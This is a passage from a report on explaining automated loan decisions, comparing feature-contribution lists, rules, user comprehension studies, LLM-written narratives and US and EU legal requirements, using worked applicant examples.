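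A better argument for length is that a short explanation can omit something the reader needs. Lage and colleagues cite a small 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, who varied the completeness of explanations of a recommendation system (how much of the truth they included) and their soundness (how much of what they included was true). Completeness was important for forming an accurate picture of the system. Lage and colleagues also cite work on clinical software by Bussone and colleagues, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the software too much, while short ones had the opposite effects.

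### What the top few rows leave out

Lists of contributions are easy to shorten, because software can sort them by size and print only the first few. A US lender might reasonably stop at four, since official guidance says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. Shortening a list can leave out information even with three features, as the loan example shows.

If the lender prints only A's two largest contributions, A sees +0.42 for debt and +0.29 for the missed payment. These and the average refusal rate of 0.375 add up to 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1. The omitted contribution is the −0.08 for the settled job, the only fact in A's favour.

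Applicant B's list is worse because the missed payment and the new job each contribute +0.08, so a two-row list must omit one of them arbitrarily. If it omits the job, B doesn't see the feature that would still lead to a refusal after the missed payment is cleared.

LIME instead shortens its lists by fitting a new formula with fewer features. For A, the two-feature formula starts at −0.30 and adds 0.78 for high debt and 0.44 for the missed payment. The total is 0.93, which is closer to the model's output of 1 than the 0.85 from the three-feature formula. But the shorter formula is wrong for an applicant with high debt, a clean record and a new job. It gives 0.48, which indicates approval, but the model refuses that applicant. The three-feature formula matches the model's decision for all eight combinations of features, and the two-feature formula matches it for seven.

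The losses can be much larger with more features. Suppose another lender's model uses 20, adds up contributions in log-odds and refuses anyone with a total above zero:

| Part of the explanation | Contribution to refusal | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −1.0 |
| Debt | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Income | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Missed payment | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Savings | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Sixteen other features, +0.1 each | +1.6 | +0.9 |

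The four largest contributions leave the total at −0.7, a 33% chance of refusal, so an applicant who saw only those rows would expect an approval. The sixteen small ones all point towards refusal and raise the total to +0.9, a 71% chance, so the model's decision is a refusal. The four largest make up 59% of all the contributions by size, but they partly cancel each other out.

A reader can sometimes tell that the hidden rows don't matter. Each is at most as large as the smallest row shown, so their total can't exceed that row's size multiplied by the number of hidden rows. Here the limit is 16 × 0.4 = 6.4, far more than the 0.7 needed to reverse the answer, so the hidden rows can't be ruled out. The lender can solve this part of the problem by printing one more row, "all other features combined: +1.6". The applicant still won't know what those features are, but will know that the four named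 ones don't account for the refusal.

Shortening the list can also hide a major reason if the data splits it across several columns. Suppose four of the sixteen features in a different applicant's file are counts of payments that were 30, 60, 90 and 120 days late, and each contributes +0.25. None of them makes the top four, although together they add 1.0, more than debt does. The lender could add them up before sorting and print "late payments: +1.0". Most applicants already understand this chunk, unlike the invented names in Lage and colleagues' experiments, and combining the rows doesn't change the total.

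Shortening a rule has a drawback too, but it is easier to measure. For instance, dropping the missed payment from A's anchor lowers its precision to 75%. A shortened list of contributions has no such figure unless the lender calculates one.

### Choosing understandable features before training

A lender can avoid hidden rows altogether by training the model on only a few features. In a 2026 study, Rossberg and colleagues did this with two datasets, one about telephone customers who might leave and one about the physical signs of smoking. They also tried to choose features that people would understand.

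The researchers first asked people to rate how understandable each feature was, and collected about 30 ratings per feature. "Hearing (right)" scored quite low despite its familiar name, perhaps because people didn't know the units. The researchers then ranked the features by how much each helped prediction, kept the best eight or nine, and chose the five most understandable of those. For comparison, they trained another model on the five most informative features, whether or not people understood them. On the medical data, the understandable set had age and weight in place of a liver enzyme and a kidney measure.

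The change made almost no difference to balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each class. On the customer data, it was 75.3% with the understandable features and 75.4% with the informative ones. On the medical data, the figures were 75.5% and 75.4%.

The benefit to readers is less certain. When 60 people saw pairs of explanations and chose the one they understood better, they favoured those with the understandable features, with an estimated probability of 64.5% for customers and about 71.5% for smoking. But when another 59 people rated explanations one at a time, on a scale from 10 to 50, the differences were 1.0 and 0.1 points, and neither was significant. A direct comparison may be more sensitive to small differences. Neither test checked whether people had understood the explanations.

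Rossberg and colleagues used five features to keep the explanations short, and didn't compare five with other numbers. Their results still show that the limit can reduce accuracy. Before choosing any features, they trained models on all of them to see how much the results varied. On the customer data, the model with all 19 features had a balanced accuracy of 73.3%, so cutting to five did not visibly reduce accuracy. On the medical data, the model with all 24 reached 83.1%, about 7.6 points more than either five-feature model. The gap may be wider, because the researchers tuned the five-feature models but left the full one at its default settings. A hospital with similar data would have to choose between a complete explanation in five rows and a model that makes fewer mistakes.

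## What people affected by a decision are shown and what they need

An applicant refused a loan rarely sees the raw output of SHAP or of a rule-learning program. Someone at the lender has turned it into a chart or a sentence and chosen the labels and brief instructions for reading it. These choices can change what the applicant understands, whether the explanation is a rule or a list of feature contributions. Researchers who study these choices usually measure how much people like an explanation and how well they answer questions about it, and the two results often differ.

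### What readers wrongly infer

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The model predicted whether a person had a high risk of a chronic disease. Participants each saw four kinds of explanation, and for each kind they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Each explanation gave enough information to decide whether only one of the two statements was true. For example, a bar chart of feature importance shows how heavily the model relies on insulin overall, but not whether more insulin raises the predicted risk.

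| Explanation | Correct about what it shows |
|---|---|
| Chart of the answer as two features vary | 85% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself (a decision tree or a formula) | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements that the explanation couldn't settle. The best result was 39%, for counterfactuals. On average, participants answered "cannot infer" for only 1.9 of their eight statements, although it was correct for four. Those who read too much into the importance chart were more confident than those who noticed what it left out.

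The results of Xuan and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that explanations which are easy to understand are also easy to over-read. The model itself was the hardest to understand, yet people over-read it about as often as the importance chart. Some may also have answered from general knowledge, since most people have heard that a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes.

The importance scores had no signs and described the whole model, so they contained less information than applicant A's table, which shows which way each feature counted. But A may still assume the table also shows whether clearing the missed payment would be enough.

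Rules invite mistakes of this kind as well. Xuan and colleagues found that people took the feature at the top of a decision tree to be the most important one, which isn't always true. The lender could rewrite its decision list like this without changing a single decision:

1. If there is no missed payment and the job is settled, approve.
2. Else if debt is high, refuse.
3. Else approve.

The original list begins with debt, and this one begins with the payment record and the job. Both describe the same model, but a reader who judged importance by position would draw different conclusions from them.

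### Adding context to a list of contributions

One remedy is to tell readers more about what they are looking at. *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) tested this with SHAP values for car insurance prices. The 80 participants, who knew little about insurance or AI, advised a fictional customer. Each contribution appeared on its own card, green if it lowered the price and red if it raised it.

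Some participants also got context, including an introduction to how the model sets prices, a note from an insurance expert on how each feature usually matters, and a card explaining that the model doesn't use gender. Others could sort the cards or look up the price for a different feature value. In one example, a different car would have cut the price from €187.22 to €143.91.

| Version | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
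|---|---|---|
| Contributions only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

People liked the version with both context and exploration best, but understood the version with context alone slightly better. Across all versions, context clearly raised satisfaction. It also raised test scores by 1.15 correct answers, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). With about 20 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. Exploration raised satisfaction but didn't improve test scores.

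The test may have missed some of what people learn by exploring, though. Its questions covered which features affected Marianne's price, in which direction, and whether they would affect someone else's price differently. None covered what would lower the price, which people could learn by trying other values. Bove and colleagues note that an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues found the reverse: interaction improved understanding but not satisfaction. They suggest that people expect so little openness from insurers that any explanation pleases them.

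### Charts, sentences and a simpler calculation

Readers might also do better with a number that is easier to define than a Shapley value. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, compared SHAP with a method called Occlusion-1. It changes one feature to a standard value, leaves the others alone, and reports how far the model's output moves. For the loan model, the standard applicant could have low debt, a clean payment record and a settled job:

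| Feature | A, SHAP | A, Occlusion-1 | B, SHAP | B, Occlusion-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | +0.42 | +1 | +0.46 | +1 |
| Missed payment | +0.29 | +1 | +0.08 | 0 |
| Job | −0.08 | 0 | +0.08 | 0 |

The Occlusion-1 columns show directly which single changes would have got each applicant the loan. However, B might take the two zeros to mean that the payment record and the job don't matter, when fixing both would get B the loan.

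The numbers also don't add up to the predicted risk. Rago and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old smoker with a 31.9% predicted risk of cancer of the gullet or stomach. Her list shows 30.8 percentage points for difficulty swallowing and 28.7 for age. The six numbers on the list total 108 points, more than three times her predicted risk.

The researchers showed people SHAP as a chart and Occlusion-1 as either a chart or a list of sentences, such as "indigestion increased this risk by 22.111%". They tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, who rated how well they understood each explanation on a scale from 0 to 10:

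| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 sentences | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Both groups felt they understood the sentences significantly better than the SHAP chart. The two charts didn't differ significantly in either group, so the preference for Occlusion-1 probably comes mostly from the sentences. The public also rated the sentences above the chart of the same numbers, but the medical students did not. No one saw SHAP values as sentences, because the researchers couldn't find a short wording that was true to the method.

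Participants then had to choose the correct meaning of the numbers from four descriptions. There was no evidence that they did better with one method than the other. Only the medical students, and only with Occlusion-1, clearly beat the 25% expected from guessing. Most people could name the feature with the largest number, so they could read the display without knowing what the numbers measured. Rago and colleagues accept that their question may have been too hard, but the descriptions were short, and most letters to applicants would explain the numbers no better.

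Chart design seems to matter less than one might expect. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested 546 people with at least a bachelor's degree on three charts of the same SHAP values. An ordinary bar chart starts every bar from a common baseline. A waterfall chart starts each bar where the last one ended, to show that the contributions add up to the prediction. A force plot puts the positive and negative contributions on one line, in opposing directions.

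People did equally well with bar and waterfall charts overall, even on questions about adding contributions together. Waterfall charts had a slight advantage on those questions only for people who had already used another chart. People did worse with force plots in the first experiment. In a second experiment, the researchers redesigned the waterfall and force plots to be more intuitive, but this didn't noticeably help.

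The type of question made a much larger difference. According to the researchers' statistical model of the first experiment, a typical person with a bar chart would correctly answer about 87% of the questions about the most important features, but only 44% of those about whether a feature raised or lowered the price and 49% of those about combined effects. The participants were graduates looking at house prices, where up and down have an obvious meaning. In a refusal letter, a minus sign can mean good news, so a lender would do better to print "counted in your favour" than "−0.08" beside A's settled job.

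In this study, people who found their chart more informative also tended to score higher on understanding the explanation. But people who knew more about AI found the charts more informative and scored slightly lower.

### When a language model writes the explanation

If people prefer sentences, a language model can write them. Zytek and colleagues (*LLMs for XAI*, 2024) gave a language model each feature's name, value, SHAP contribution and average value, and asked for a simple narrative. They looked for fluent, short text that added useful background. A follow-up system, *Explingo* (2024), used a second language model to grade the narratives so developers wouldn't need human graders.

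Readers seem to like narrative explanations. *How good is my story?* (2024) cites a pilot study in which participants preferred narratives to SHAP charts on a range of measures. *NEURON* (2026), a system that explains predictions to clinicians, reports an overall score of 0.807 for its narratives and 0.558 for plain SHAP values on criteria meant to reflect human judgement. Its narratives covered features that made up 94% of the total SHAP contribution.

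None of these scores shows that a reader can predict or challenge a decision. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) argues that people treat such narratives as a reason to trust the model but aren't helped by them to decide. It cites research in which people were as satisfied with empty explanations as with ones they could act on, and other research in which fluent explanations kept people trusting wrong answers. It also cites evidence that language models used as graders match people when judging general quality but are weaker at checking numbers.

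Developers test whether a narrative agrees with the SHAP values it describes. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts three facts from the narrative about each of the four most important features: its rank, whether it raised or lowered the prediction, and its value. A program compares these facts with the table the narrative was based on. Another language model then turns any mismatch into instructions for a rewrite.

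Suppose A's narrative includes the sentence "your short time in your job also counted against you". Checking it against the SHAP values would catch this error, because the value for A's job is negative. The check would miss an invented reason, such as "people with missed payments often lose their jobs", because SHAP values contain no reasons to compare it with. *How good is my story?* explores using a language model to measure how surprising such additions are. This may catch nonsense, but it could miss a false reason that sounds plausible.

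Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models write explanations for 100 people who got an unfavourable prediction in each of four datasets, covering credit, employment and education. The explanations sometimes included plausible but false statements. For example, a language model could easily give a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal, since almost any fact can sound like a reason. The applicant might then try to change something that was already helping.

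Some social groups received more of the false statements than others because the feature values that triggered them were more common in those groups. When the language models were also given a person's sex, age or race, they sometimes produced shorter or more negative explanations for members of disadvantaged groups. The classifier hadn't used those details, so this unfairness came entirely from the rewriting. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that using a more accurate language model removed the differences in errors, and that withholding the personal details mostly removed the differences in length and tone.

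A lender whose classifier uses three features can avoid this risk by writing a sentence for each feature and direction in advance and having a program pick the right ones. Language models become more attractive when there are many features, or when the text should compare the applicant with others. One narrative in the study compared the 48 months an applicant requested for repayment with the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. This comparison is more informative than the feature's contribution alone, and a fixed template could include it too.

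### Rules and contributions together

Contributions show how much each feature mattered and rules show which combination of conditions led to the answer, so some researchers display both. *FIPER* (Cappuccio, Fadda and colleagues, 2024) puts a column of SHAP values beside a chart of each feature. The chart shows how the feature varies in the data, where the applicant falls, and the range the rule requires. The SHAP values set the order of the rows, so when a rule has many conditions, the ones that seem to matter most come first.

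Fifteen master's students in data science used a rule shown as plain text, as a row of graphical blocks, and in a combined display. They listed the features in the rule, looked for conditions that made no difference, and picked the most important condition. They made fewer errors with the combined display but took longer, and ten of them liked it best.

The comparison gave the combined display an advantage because only it included SHAP values, which help with the question about importance. No version showed contributions alone. The result therefore shows that contributions help data scientists read a long rule, but not that a mixed format is better than either format by itself, or that an applicant could use one. Rawshan and colleagues' mixed group doesn't test the combination either, since its members saw only one format at a time.

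*XALIGN* displays rules and three attribution methods in one view. For each range of a feature, colour shows the average contribution and the size of a square shows how many rules use that range. All three specialists interviewed agreed that they could see which features drove the predictions and that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The weather scientist among them, who had no background in explaining AI, found it harder to connect the rules with the contributions.

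This difficulty is understandable because the two parts of the display count different things. A feature can appear in hundreds of rules that each decide very few cases, so its square is large but its contribution is small. A specialist can investigate an apparent conflict like this, but an applicant would have no way to tell whether the model, the rules or the contributions were wrong.

For a lay reader, a mixed explanation probably has to be much simpler. A's explanation could read, "We refused the loan because your debt is high and you missed a payment. Your debt counted more." The first sentence comes from the rule and the second from the feature contributions.

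### What a refused applicant wants to know

The best explanation also depends on the outcome of the decision for the reader. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked people which explanations they preferred for online adverts and loan decisions. People generally preferred a list of important features to a counterfactual, but counterfactuals became more acceptable after a bad result such as a refused loan. For loans, people also preferred specific features to broad categories, so they may prefer "missed a payment in March" to "payment behaviour".

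Ramon and colleagues expected the stronger preference for counterfactuals after a refusal, because a counterfactual then describes how the result could have been good. Someone who has just received a loan has little use for a list of changes that would have led to a refusal. But the study measured only preferences, not understanding. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, barely half of the answers about what a counterfactual showed were correct, so even readers who want one may need it in very plain words.

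### Principal reasons under US credit rules

The law limits a lender's choice of format by setting a minimum for what it must tell refused applicants. In the US, Regulation B gives them a right to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. Telling them that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must give factors it actually used, and can't leave out a principal one.

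Feature contributions fit these rules well. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons in a points-based score, and both produce something like a list of contributions. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

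In the points version of the loan model, A scores 1 point worse than average on debt, 0.5 worse on the payment record and 0.5 better on the job, whichever of the two averages the lender uses. The principal reasons are therefore debt and the missed payment. In the wording of the official sample notice, A would read "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others".

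A decision list can easily lead to a defective notice here. The first rule that matches A is rule 2, "if there is a missed payment, refuse", so a program that copied out only that rule would leave out A's debt. Without the debt, A would have got the loan. The matching rule in the decision set includes both the missed payment and the debt.

The commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is acceptable without "too short". B's notice could list debt, the missed payment and length of employment. All three reasons would be correct, and they are within the suggested maximum of four. But B couldn't tell from the notice that clearing the missed payment alone wouldn't change the decision.

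### The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment

European law requires something closer to what B needs. In the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

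Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that a trade secret protected the rest. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. The information CK received even suggested that her credit was very good, according to heise online's *ECJ: Credit rating agencies must justify decisions on request*. The vague statement about weights left her with no idea why she was refused.

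A court-appointed expert then proposed giving CK the data about her, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores calculated with the same formula over the surrounding year, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can ask for an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release.

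The Court also suggested that in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. heise online describes such information as potentially sufficient, so a lender can't assume that it is compulsory or that it guarantees compliance. A company can't simply cite trade secrets and refuse to explain. It has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

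The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, classes credit scoring as high-risk. Article 86 provides for a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. That wording is neutral between rules and feature contributions.

### Letters for A and B

An explanation for A that followed the Court's suggestion could read:

> We considered your debt, your payment record and how long you have been in your job. We would have approved the loan if your debt had been 40% of your income or less, or if you had not missed a payment in the last year. Your time in your job did not count against you.

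B's letter needs an extra sentence:

> We based our decision on your debt, your payment record and how long you have been in your job. We would have approved the loan if your debt had been 40% of your income or less. With your present debt, you would have needed both a clean payment record and at least a year in your job.

Neither letter contains a number for a feature's contribution, and neither follows the layout of a decision list or set. Both also name the principal reasons that a US notice requires. The formats in this report would meet the two standards for A roughly as follows:

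| What A receives | Principal reasons (US) | What would have changed the result (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Table of contributions | Yes, in the top two rows | No |
| Rule 2 of the decision list alone | No, debt is missing | Only in part |
| Whole decision list | Yes, but A has to find them | Yes, if A works it out |
| Matching rule of the decision set | Yes | Only with the other rules |
| Letter describing the changes | Yes | Yes |

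Showing someone one matching rule isn't enough, because another refusal rule might also apply. B matches both refusal rules in the decision set, so a lender that sent only the rule about the missed payment would mislead B.

A lender that uses the rules to make its decisions can also publish them as the procedure it applied. It can hardly describe a surrogate that way if the surrogate's output differs from the model's for one applicant in ten, or if its explanation includes an overdraft that the model never used.

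A lender with a complex model can still write letters like these by rerunning the application with different data, but it has to choose which changes to try. With 20 yes/no features there are 20 single changes and 190 pairs, and B's case shows that testing only single changes can miss the one an applicant needs. Many pairs will be useless to the applicant, such as those that require the applicant to be younger. The lender could start with the features that people can realistically change, and check each suggested change against the model before printing it.
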